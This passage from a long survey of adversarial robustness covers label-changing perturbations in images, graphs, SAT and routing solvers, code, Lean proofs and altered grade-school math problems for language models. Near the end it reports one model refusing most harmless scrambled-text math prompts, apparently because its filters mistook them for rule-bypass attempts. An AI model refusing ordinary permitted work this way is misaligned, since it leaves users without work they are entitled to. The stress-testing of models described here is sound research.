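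Other defences did badly too. The Binary-ABS model had a reported accuracy of 60% under conventional attacks of size 0.4. On the program's images that people labelled differently from the originals, its labels matched people's 8% of the time, compared with 51% for a model with no defence. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models against increasingly large changes, and those trained against larger changes matched people's labels less often.

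Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred, upright and clean. In such a collection, crude features can predict the label and also withstand large changes. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, but would hardly identify an 8 in handwriting generally. Training on shifted and rotated digits made models rely less on such shortcuts and agree with people more often. Even then, models trained to resist large changes agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

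If the distance itself is flawed, choosing a better ε would not solve this. Suppose a harmless change to an image has size 5 and a change that turns it into another class has size 3. A model that is robust only up to size 2 may misclassify the image after the harmless change, while one that is robust up to size 5 must misclassify it after the other change, because it keeps the original label. To avoid both errors, a distance would have to put every image closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program could then use one labelled example per class and give each new image the label of the nearest example.

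Changes within the standard budget of 8/255 can alter the correct label of a colour photograph. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 model and collected the 2,629 test images it got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people chose the same label instead of the original, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

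Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The correction is rough, since all three people belonged to the research team and examined only images that one model had misclassified. It also removes only unfair errors. The model could still get credit for keeping the old label on an image that now shows something else, because nobody relabelled the 7,371 images it classified "correctly".

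### Finding a reference for real graphs

If an always-correct reference classifier were practical for everyday use, people could use it instead of the model. It is therefore most useful where it is practical only in experiments. Human readers can serve as the reference for short texts, as they did in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and a proof can establish the correct answer to some mathematical problems. For a large citation network, no known procedure gives the label probabilities, and a person can't easily judge what the pattern of links implies about one paper.

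Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure over-robustness directly on real graphs, so they measured how many added edges a prediction withstood. In the synthetic graphs with K up to 3, the correct label changed on average after no more edits than the node had neighbours. In Cora-ML, most of a graph convolutional network's predictions withstood several times as many added edges as the node had neighbours. For nodes with a single neighbour, the median was over 10 added edges. Label propagation lowered these numbers with almost no change in accuracy (86.7% instead of 87.1%).

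They conjecture that the most stable predictions are over-robust. The comparison is suggestive, but it depends on how much the citations reveal about a paper's topic. If a paper's words leave no doubt about its topic, a model should ignore ten unusual citations, just as the Bayes classifier nearly ignores a few edges at K = 5. In the tests by Chen, Yang and colleagues on Cora, a network that used only the words did far worse than networks that also used the citations. So the words aren't enough to identify every paper's topic, but they may well be enough for the papers whose predictions are most stable.

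*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses a rule of thumb based on the synthetic results. It limits the changes at each node to half the node's degree, rounded down, or to a quarter for a large network of arXiv papers. When only the total number of changes to the graph was limited, many of the nodes that the attack caused the model to misclassify had received more changes than they had neighbours. Training against such attacks can produce over-robustness. On a small social network, a model trained without the per-node limit made almost no use of the edges, while one trained with it still used them.

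Limiting edge changes to half a node's degree is a sensible default but doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. In the synthetic model, the rule allows two changes to a node with three neighbours in its own class and two in the other. If we ignore the node's features, adding two edges to the other class is enough to change its label. The rule also forbids any change to a node with one neighbour, even if its features make its class obvious.

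In *AHSG*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to design an attack that preserves meaning. They describe each node by the output of a trained network's first layer, and assume that this description has one part shared by the whole class and another that varies from node to node. The attack replaces a node's description with a weighted mixture of descriptions from the same class, which should keep the shared part. It chooses weights that mislead the network's next layer, then searches for edge changes that would produce the mixture.

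To check the result, Yuan and colleagues generated synthetic graphs in the same way and used the Bayes classifier as the reference. The table shows how often the reference still gave the correct label and how often a graph convolutional network did.

| Attack | Reference still correct | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Five earlier attacks | 77.4% to 83.2% | 59.3% to 65.3% |
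| AHSG | 90.3% | 58.6% |

AHSG did slightly more damage to the network than the earlier attacks and changed far fewer correct labels, so an attack can be effective without relying on changed labels, at least on these graphs. On Cora and the other real graphs, Yuan and colleagues had no independent way to check the correct labels. The only evidence that the attack preserved meaning there comes from the first layer of a trained network. That network may have learned the wrong idea of what defines a class, in which case the attack would preserve the mistake too.

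Most work on graphs still defines attacks by the size of the change alone, as Liu and colleagues do for their verifier. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a survey from June 2026, likewise describes the attacker's options as all graphs within a given distance of the original, with no condition on the label.

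## Can the correct answer be guaranteed instead?

Some problems have answers that follow from logic or arithmetic, so an attacker can change the problem and keep track of the correct answer. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) use this to define perturbations for neural solvers, which are networks trained to solve such problems. They call a perturbation set sound if the correct answer to every altered problem is provably known, and efficient if finding that answer does not require solving the altered problem from scratch.

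Let Y be a solution to the original problem x, G(x, Y) the set of permitted alterations, and h a rule that gives the new solution. The attack on a solver f is then

maximise L(f(x′), Y′) over all x′ in G(x, Y), where Y′ = h(x′, x, Y)

In the usual attack on images, the label y stays fixed whatever the attacker does. Here the solution changes with the problem.

### Three rules for logical formulas

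Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can take true-or-false values that make the whole formula true. The standard form is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

This formula is satisfiable because it is true when a and c are true and b is false. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but finding one that works can be hard. Forty variables have about 1.1 trillion possible assignments, and no known method is fast on every formula.

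Geisler and colleagues give one rule for satisfiable formulas and two for unsatisfiable ones. If an attacker knows one satisfying assignment, they may add and remove literals freely, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the assignment makes true. In the example, the true literals are a, c and "not b", so the attacker may produce

(a) and (not a or b or c) and (not b)

The old assignment still works, but the rule is stricter than necessary. It forbids deleting c from the second clause of the original formula, because the remaining literal, "not a", is false under the known assignment. But the formula would still be satisfiable after that deletion, with b true and a and c false.

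The next formula is unsatisfiable, because each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false:

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

An attacker may delete literals from an unsatisfiable formula as long as each clause keeps at least one. For instance, shortening the first clause to (a) removes one way of satisfying it and adds none, so the formula stays unsatisfiable. Deleting the whole clause would break the rule, and setting a and b to false would then satisfy the remaining three clauses.

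The last rule lets an attacker add, change or remove whole clauses, as long as some group of clauses that contradict each other remains. The four clauses above are such a group, so adding (c or not d) and (a or d) cannot make the formula satisfiable.

A sound change may also reverse the answer. Adding the clauses (d) and (not d) to any satisfiable formula makes it unsatisfiable, and showing this doesn't require a solver. Geisler and colleagues mention such changes, but their own attacks on formulas kept the yes-or-no answer the same.

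### Adding a city to the shortest route

In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Adding a city Z changes the answer, but sometimes in a predictable way. Write d for the distance between two cities. Going from P to Q by way of Z costs an extra

detour(P, Q) = d(P, Z) + d(Q, Z) − d(P, Q)

Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the best route and have a smaller detour than any other pair of cities. Then the new best route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q.

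To see why, suppose the new best route places Z between two cities R and S. Removing Z leaves a route through the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best route. The new best route is therefore at least as long as the old one plus detour(R, S). But inserting Z between P and Q gives a route of exactly the old length plus detour(P, Q). So detour(R, S) can't exceed detour(P, Q), which is true only if R and S are P and Q.

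Four cities lie at the corners of a rectangle: A (0, 0), B (4, 0), C (4, 3) and D (0, 3). The shortest round trip follows the edges and has length 14. The new city Z is at (2, −1.5).

| Pair | Detour through Z |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2.5 + 2.5 − 4 = 1 |
| A and C, or B and D | 2.5 + 4.92 − 5 = 2.42 |
| A and D, or B and C | 2.5 + 4.92 − 3 = 4.42 |
| C and D | 4.92 + 4.92 − 4 = 5.85 |

The detour through Z is smallest between A and B, so the new best route is A–Z–B–C–D, with length 15. If Z were at the centre of the rectangle, the condition would fail, and the attacker would have to place Z elsewhere.

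For cities on a flat map, Geisler and colleagues use a shortcut. They skip pairs of cities that lie on the outer boundary (the convex hull) but are not next to each other on it, because the best route never crosses itself. This works if the new city is inside the boundary, but it can fail if the city is outside. For example, with cities at A (0, 0), B (2, 0.5), C (6, 0) and D (3, −0.5), and a new city Z at (3, 4), the shortcut skips the pair A and C and accepts Z between B and C, for a route of length 16.78. The route A–Z–C–D–B is shorter, at 16.52. The full condition rejects inserting Z between B and C, because the detour there is 4.61, while the detour between A and C is only 4. The experiments used the shortcut, but Geisler and colleagues report checking empirically that their perturbation sets were sound, so this failure probably affected few cases.

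The rules also require a solution to the original problem, even though they avoid solving the altered one. For the routes, Geisler and colleagues used a conventional solver and describe its solutions as near-optimal, so the guarantee for the altered route is only as good as the starting route.

### A budget that does not measure visibility

Anyone who compares the two maps will notice five cities added to a map of 20. This doesn't matter under the new definition, because the larger map is a legitimate problem that a delivery company might have. Any number of permitted edits to a formula still produces a formula, whereas enough changes to an image can turn it into a meaningless grey square.

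Geisler and colleagues still limit the number of changes, but they use the limit to represent how far the problems a neural solver is later given might differ from those it trained on. Such shifts are a particular concern for hard problems because labelled training data are difficult to produce. A fast generator that builds problems with known answers covers only an easier part of the task and may leave superficial clues to the answer. Labelling random problems by solving them avoids this, but it takes so long that the sample is sparse. An attack searches the gaps around the training examples for problems that the solver gets wrong.

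Limiting only the size of the perturbation would not have preserved the answers. NeuroSAT, the solver in the main experiments, is trained on pairs of formulas. The generator adds clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, then removes the last clause to get a satisfiable partner. The two formulas differ by one clause and have opposite answers, so a solver that ignored every one-clause change would be over-robust.

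Soundness also means that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. The attack scores each altered problem against its true answer, so a perfect solver makes no errors on original or altered problems. This result resembles the theorem about Bayes classifiers on graphs, but needs no assumption about which label is most probable. A network too small to solve every formula may still have to lose accuracy on one kind of problem to gain it on another.

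### What the attacks did to solvers from 2018 and 2019

NeuroSAT is a graph neural network that represents a formula as a graph, with one node per literal, one node per clause, and an edge between each clause and every literal it contains. The attack treats each edge as a number between 0 and 1, uses the network's gradients to find harmful changes, and then rounds the result to a real formula that obeys the rules.

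Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. An attack that changed 0.2% of the literals reduced the share of satisfiable formulas it recognised to below 50%, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. With a 5% budget, a single step of the gradient method cut accuracy on satisfiable formulas from 79% to 26%, while one random alteration cut it only to 74%. It took an average of 9,532 random attempts to do as much damage as the full attack.

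Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, probably because NeuroSAT outputs "unsatisfiable" unless it finds a solution, and these formulas have none. Deleting literals from them fooled the network in about 30% of cases.

The difficulty of the altered formulas was mostly specific to the network. To check whether they were simply harder, Geisler and colleagues gave 100 formulas of each kind to two conventional solvers. Both solved the altered unsatisfiable formulas faster on average than the originals. On satisfiable ones, one solver needed about the same time and the other somewhat longer (0.14 milliseconds instead of 0.10).

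They then fine-tuned NeuroSAT for ten more rounds, altering 5% of the training formulas. The table compares this with ordinary training and with training on a 10% larger set.

| Test formulas | Ordinary training | More data | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 variables, unaltered | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10 to 40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50 to 100 variables, unaltered | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
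| 50 to 100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| SATLIB, an outside benchmark | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |

The gains are modest, and the fall on SATLIB is within the variation between training runs. Severely altering satisfiable formulas made training worse, so Geisler and colleagues lowered the budget for altering them to 1%. They suspect the network lacks the capacity to learn from the harder cases.

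The attack on routes added five cities. One network predicts whether a route below a given length exists, and when one did, the attack made the prediction wrong in most cases. Another network proposes a route. With the added cities, its routes were more than 2% longer than the best one on maps that started with 20 cities. A simple rule of thumb for building routes produces ones that are 2.3% too long on unaltered maps.

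These networks were research subjects more than practical tools, and so are their successors. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) reports that its graph networks can't compete with conventional solvers, which handle formulas with millions of variables. But it also finds that the networks work on problems beyond their training distribution.

### Counting patterns in a graph

In *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to counting the copies of a small pattern, such as a triangle, in a graph. Ordinary graph networks can't do this in general. Without node features, they give the same output for two separate triangles and a ring of six nodes. Campi and colleagues tested two stronger designs, PPGN and I²-GNN, which in theory can count patterns of three and four nodes respectively.

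The attacker adds or deletes edges, and a program updates the count after each edit. It doesn't need to recount the whole graph. An edit can only affect patterns that contain both ends of the edge, so the program looks at the nodes within d steps of one end, where d is the greatest distance between two nodes of the pattern. Then

new count = old count + (local count after the edit) − (local count before it)

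Adding a diagonal to a ring of four nodes, for example, raises the triangle count by two.

Campi and colleagues define three perturbation sets. The widest contains every graph within the budget, however many copies of the pattern it has. The count-preserving set contains only those with the same number of copies as the original graph. The subgraph-preserving set contains only those with the same copies, none lost or created. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and node 4 has one edge, to node 3. If an attacker deletes the edge 1–2 and adds 2–4, the graph still has one triangle, but it now consists of nodes 2, 3 and 4, so the new graph can be in the count-preserving set but not the subgraph-preserving set.

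An attack succeeded if the network's rounded count was right before the change and wrong after it, and if its error more than doubled. The figures below are roughly the average success rates over budgets from 1% to 25% of the edges. A four-cycle is a ring of four nodes with no diagonals.

| Permitted changes | Triangles, PPGN | Triangles, I²-GNN | Four-cycles, PPGN | Four-cycles, I²-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
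| Any, with the count updated | 18% | 20% | 95% | 88% |
| Count-preserving | 9% | 0% | 92% | 76% |
| Subgraph-preserving | 9% | 0% | 85% | 66% |

PPGN's failure on four-cycles is unsurprising, since the theoretical guarantee covers only patterns of three nodes. The result for I²-GNN is more informative, because a network of this design could count four-cycles correctly, but training did not produce a network that does.

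The two stricter sets give the same results for triangles because the search makes one edit at a time and keeps the triangle count constant throughout. A single edit can create triangles or destroy them, but not both, so an edit that keeps the count leaves every triangle in place. The search therefore cannot reach the example with nodes 1 to 4, even though the count-preserving set contains it.

### Routing problems without an exact rule

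Few recent attacks on routing solvers have an equally strong guarantee. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, ROCO, that ensures only that the optimal cost does not rise, for example by lowering the cost of part of the problem. The new optimum is unknown, but if the solver returns a solution with a higher cost than the old optimum, that solution is certainly not optimal.

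Their own attack moves the inputs in whatever direction worsens the solver's answers, which they compare with those of conventional approximate methods. On some knapsack problems (choosing items to pack within a weight limit), the neural solvers scored about 3% better than this baseline. The baseline was therefore not the true optimum, and the measured gap only shows which method did better.

One can always rerun a solver after each change. *Beyond Solving* (2026) labels altered routing problems this way, but notes that even one problem can require many runs. Its labels also depend on the chosen solver, so they are provably correct only if that solver is exact.

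### Code: tested more often than proved

A computer program also has exact behaviour, and many edits, such as renaming a variable, should leave that behaviour unchanged. But no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so researchers rely on types of edit that they believe preserve behaviour.

Code transformations presented as preserving a program's behaviour often change it. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, implemented 39 such transformations from four publications. They checked up to 20 altered functions for each one by hand and found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did.

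Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested their edits more thoroughly. They wrote 14 transformations, such as swapping the two branches of an "if" statement and negating its condition, and applied each wherever it fitted in three software projects. All 42,971 tests gave the same result as before. They note that this is not a proof, because tests cover only some of a program's behaviour.

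They then asked AI coding agents to fix bugs in original and rewritten projects. The share of bugs fixed was up to 6.7 percentage points lower in the rewritten projects, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. They chose the edits at random, so a deliberate attacker could do more harm. Some edits planted unused code containing words from the bug report. When edits added too much of this code, agents often noticed it and restored the original files, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the amount. So an edit can preserve a program's behaviour and still be noticeable to the model under attack.

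Other benchmarks include edits that do change behaviour, so they can also reveal over-robustness. *EquiBench* (2025) tests whether language models can tell if two programs are equivalent, and half of its 2,400 pairs are not. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) also generates both equivalent and non-equivalent pairs.

### Formal proofs and the limits of equivalence

Formal mathematics comes closest to the original standard. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 488 Lean problems in 5 to 15 ways each and attaches a Lean certificate of equivalence to every rewrite. The certificate must show that each version implies the other, because a one-way implication can lose information. For example, "x is greater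 than 1" implies "x is greater than 0", but the second doesn't imply the first.

Even so, the researchers also filtered the rewrites by hand to remove any that had changed the mathematical content. A check for logical equivalence can't catch these changes, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's last theorem imply each other, but they are different problems. A certificate can therefore guarantee that an altered statement is true without guaranteeing that it is as hard to prove as the original.

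DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a small open model, had eight attempts at each problem. In one half of the benchmark, it proved 78.4% of the original statements and 71.1% of randomly chosen rewrites. In the other half, it proved 61.7% of the originals and 59.7% of the rewrites. Dividing the attempts among eight versions of a problem recovered most or all of the loss. This remedy is safe because Lean checks every proof, and the known rewriting steps turn a proof of a rewrite into a proof of the original.

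In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts to reformulate 30 problems. Most models solved the originals substantially more often than the reformulations. In one example, the original describes a triangle as all weighted averages of three points, and the new version calls it the smallest convex set containing them. The two descriptions are equivalent, but a prover may need an extra step to connect them, so part of the drop could be due to the new version being harder.

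*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests the translation of ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. Some of its edits alter a single value, symbol or proof step, and a faithful translation must reflect the change.

### When a formula becomes a story

When a language model receives a logical formula as text, the guarantee depends on the translation. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) generated formulas with at most two literals per clause that were known from their construction to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. It then reordered clauses, renamed variables and added filler clauses. The filler used only new variables, each either always negated or never negated, so it was easy to satisfy and could not affect the rest of the formula.

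Reordering significantly changed accuracy for every type of formula, though it improved accuracy for one type. Adding filler without changing the rest of the formula lowered accuracy for three of the four types. The models also had to give a satisfying assignment, which a program can check. For one type of satisfiable formula with 50 clauses, the model GPT-OSS-120B always answered "satisfiable" but gave a valid assignment only 8.3% of the time.

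Fixed sentence templates preserved the guarantee in English because each sentence corresponds to exactly one clause. In another version, a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, and accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points. A language model checked whether the paragraphs still expressed the right clauses, and 95.4% passed at the first attempt, but there is no proof that the accepted paragraphs are correct. If the checker wrongly accepted 1% of the paragraphs, about two in five stories with 50 clauses would contain at least one wrong clause, and some answers marked wrong might be correct for the problem the story actually describes.

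## What counts as the same problem for a language model?

When a problem is written as an ordinary story, usually no rule proves which changes leave it the same problem. Most research on this question uses GSM8K, a 2021 collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. In one of them, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the reader has to find the total, 48 + 24 = 72.

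A change to this problem can preserve the answer, the method (halve, then add), the mathematical difficulty, and how easily a person can read the text.

| Alteration | Example | Answer | Method | Difficulty | Reader's ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "May brought Natalia half of April's 48 clip sales. What was her total?" | Same | Same | Same | About the same |
| New name | Omar sells the clips | Same | Same | Same | Same |
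| New numbers | 30 clips in April, a fifth as many in May | Now 36 | Same | Depends on the numbers | About the same |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Each clip is 5 centimetres long." | Same | Same | Slightly higher, since the reader must decide what matters | Slightly lower |
| Scrambled formatting | "ailataN slles 84 spilc ni lirpA" | Same, once decoded | Same, after a decoding step | Same, once decoded | Much lower |

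The new numbers come from Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*.

None of the four properties guarantees the others. If the text gives May's sales as 24, the answer is still 72, but the solver no longer has to halve April's sales. If Natalia sells 4,836 clips in April and a thirteenth as many in May, the method is the same, but most people would want to work it out on paper. Reversing the letters doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes the text slow to read, and a reader who doesn't notice that the digits are reversed too will read 48 as 84 and answer 126.

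Researchers usually state which property they intend to preserve when they alter a problem. Barker and colleagues list seven kinds of change and what each should preserve. For example, changing the numbers should leave the reasoning steps the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expects the same answer when irrelevant sentences or padding are added to a text. Neither requires the altered text to be as easy as the original.

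### From distractor sentences to templates

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested reading-comprehension programs by adding to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not affect the answer. Freda Shi and colleagues applied the idea to GSM8K in 2023 to create GSM-IC, where "IC" stands for "irrelevant context".

The best-known successor is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. In a separate test they added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 65%, and that Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

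MATH-Perturb, by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues (2025), used harder problems and distinguished two kinds of change. The original method still solves the "simple" version of each problem but not the "hard" version. A model that applies the old method to the hard version makes a different mistake from one that fails when only a name changes.

The early distractors often contained numbers, so it was unclear whether the extra sentence or the extra number lowered accuracy. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*. For example, they took a problem about a man who renovates a house and added either that he runs for exercise or that he runs 60 metres in each sprint. Sentences without numbers barely affected most models. Adding one sentence with a number lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on GSM8K from 97.4% to 95.7%, and that of gemma-2-2b,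 a small open model, from 63.5% to 47.5%. When there were twice as many added sentences as original ones, o3 still scored 93.9%, but gemma-2-2b fell to 12.0%.

The numbered sentences came from other GSM8K problems, and a program inserted them at random, so they are unlikely to change the answer. But a stray sentence about what "he" paid for something could change the man's profit, and the risk grows with each added sentence.

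### Are the new numbers harder?

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-ran the name-and-number test from GSM-Symbolic on 20 open models. The 50 versions of a problem share an underlying difficulty, so 5,000 answers carry much less information than answers to 5,000 unrelated questions. With a statistical model that allowed for this, performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models.

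They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a problem. Natalia's 48 clips add 1.68 to the total, and 4,836 clips would add 3.68. After they controlled for number size, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant, so the templates had changed the difficulty of the problems even though they kept the method the same.

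Mirzadeh and colleagues tested significance by comparing the 50 scores on new versions with a single score on the 100 originals, as if that score were exact. They acknowledge that their results would not be significant under the test critics prefer, but they don't think extensive testing adds much to their main point. The re-analysis doesn't settle the matter either, because a non-significant drop can still be real, and Długosz and colleagues left out both OpenAI's models and the versions with irrelevant clauses.

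Barker and colleagues tried to avoid large numbers. Their program extracts a formula, such as 48 + 48/2, from each problem, checks that it gives the known answer, then picks new values and recalculates the answer. On 732 altered GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 (70B) 80.6% and Gemma 4 (31B) 74.2%. On two collections of shorter, more regular problems, all three scored above 96%.

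The paper reports drops of 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K, but it exaggerates them by measuring from 100%. GPT-OSS had solved all 732 original problems, but the other two models had solved only 81% to 83% of the full GSM8K sample. Some of GPT-OSS's successes were probably lucky too, so it might not solve all the unaltered problems again. The checks on the new problems were also mostly automatic, so a few of those problems may be faulty.

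### Changing the story but not the sum

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changes a problem's story but keeps its numbers and answer. For example, a plague that infects people becomes a rumour that spreads. Language models wrote the variants, a program checked that the numbers matched, and two people reviewed each variant for quality and coherence. Fewer than 3% failed the review. The researchers also applied the method to already altered problems, including those in GSM-Plus, a 2024 collection with new wording, numbers, operations and distractors. The table shows the average fall in accuracy across 14 models, compared with the original GSM8K.

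| Test set | What differs from GSM8K | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Wording | 1.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Names and numbers | 2.4 |
| GSM8K-SEM | Story | 4.0 |
| GSM-Plus | Several kinds of change | 5.4 |
| GSM-Symbolic-SEM | Names, numbers and story | 8.3 |
| GSM-Plus-SEM | Several kinds of change, and story | 13.5 |

Some of this drop comes from how the researchers selected the variants. Three other models attempted every variant first, and if all three agreed, the researchers kept the variant only if its wording was moderately similar to the original. This removed many easy variants. The strictest setting removed all of them, and the average drop for the combined changes rose to about 28%.

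The changes did not always preserve the method either. In one variant, a shopper has $1,100 and spends all but $11. In another, which models solved less often, she ends up with 1% of her money as change, so the reader has to calculate the $11. The second text also says that she "spent $1100". If she handed over $1,100 and got $11 back, she bought 1,088 of the item. But if she spent the full $1,100, as the text literally says, she bought 1,099.

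Some variants were easier than the originals. One GSM8K problem asks what a man earned in April from a weekly wage and bonus, without saying how many weeks to count. A variant specified four weeks, and models did better on it.

During quality checks, Singh and colleagues also found variants whose numbers had changed by mistake, making the old answer wrong. Models sometimes gave the old answer anyway, which is over-robustness. This is better evidence of memorisation than a drop in accuracy, because a model that just found the new problem harder would be unlikely to give the old answer.

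### "$5" and "5 dollars"

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) makes the smallest changes of the 2026 studies. Each of its 677 pairs contains a GSM8K problem and a copy with different character names or number formats, for example "5 dollars" instead of "$5". Both changes keep the answer, the method and the difficulty, and hardly affect a reader. The table shows how often three small open models solved the original but failed the altered version.

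| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates count only changes from right to wrong. If 30 answers in 100 went from right to wrong and 25 went from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 5 points. The figures therefore show that the models' answers are unstable, but not how much worse the models do on the altered problems.

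Han and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors inside the models. A language model processes text in successive layers, and a method called the logit lens shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The predictions for the two versions diverged earlier in pairs where the answer went wrong. For Mistral, they diverged at layer 9.1 of 32 on average in these pairs, compared with 11.6 in the others.

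In another test, the researchers copied the internal values for the altered words from the successful run into the failed run, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen, so models of similar size evidently fail in different ways. The best attempt at a repair shifted Llama's internal values towards those for the original wording, but it fixed only 12.2% of Llama's failures.

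### Scrambled text

Typing errors make a text harder to read without changing the mathematics. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text much more heavily. It applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Some reverse the letters of each word or the order of the words. Others interleave two problems or write the text back and forth across a grid. One replaces words with their opposites and supplies a glossary.

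Each change follows a fixed rule, and a program can undo it exactly, so the answer is certain to stay the same. If the text needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule, and the model has to restore the original before solving the problem.

| Model | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52%, mostly refusals |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

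Claude refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to bypass its rules. If so, a change can preserve the answer and still trigger the filters, though the resulting refusal isn't a failure of reasoning.

The changes keep the mathematics equally hard but not the whole task, although the paper describes them as keeping the difficulty constant. Scrambling breaks familiar words into unusual tokens, so a text can become much harder for a model than for a person. Gemini's score on the 2024 problems also depended on the direction of the text. It scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Nemotron-7B solved no problems when the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, and it used 27,000 tokens on average. Answers that reached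 the limit of about 32,000 tokens counted as wrong, so some failures may reflect a lack of space to decode the text.

### Counting cities and counting chemicals

Most word problems mix reading, reasoning and arithmetic. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tests only counting. Its benchmark, WhatCounts, gives a model a list such as "Paris | Lagos | Lima" and asks how many items it contains. The items are cities, chemicals, people's names, addresses, phone numbers or emojis. The lists have no duplicates, and the model should count every item. The semantic gap is a model's accuracy on its best kind of item minus its accuracy on its worst.

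| Model | Semantic gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 |

The paper's headline figure of over 40% applies only to o3. Chance can't plausibly explain o3's gap of 41 points, but the smaller gaps may be largely due to chance. The published gaps are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests that each accuracy comes from 80 lists. If so, a model that was right half the time on every kind of item would still show an average gap of about 14 points, because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of six accuracies.

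Ríos-García and colleagues checked several other explanations. Telling the models which symbol separated the items, or putting tags around every item, left the gaps for o3 and Claude almost unchanged. When the lists had equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of items, every gap exceeded 25 points. That control is less convincing, because a list of emojis then contains more items than a list of addresses and is probably harder to count. Letting the models run Python code, which counts exactly, raised their accuracy but also widened the gap.

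At least for o3, two lists of the same length are different problems, even though they have the same answer, method and formal difficulty.

### Five visible tokens

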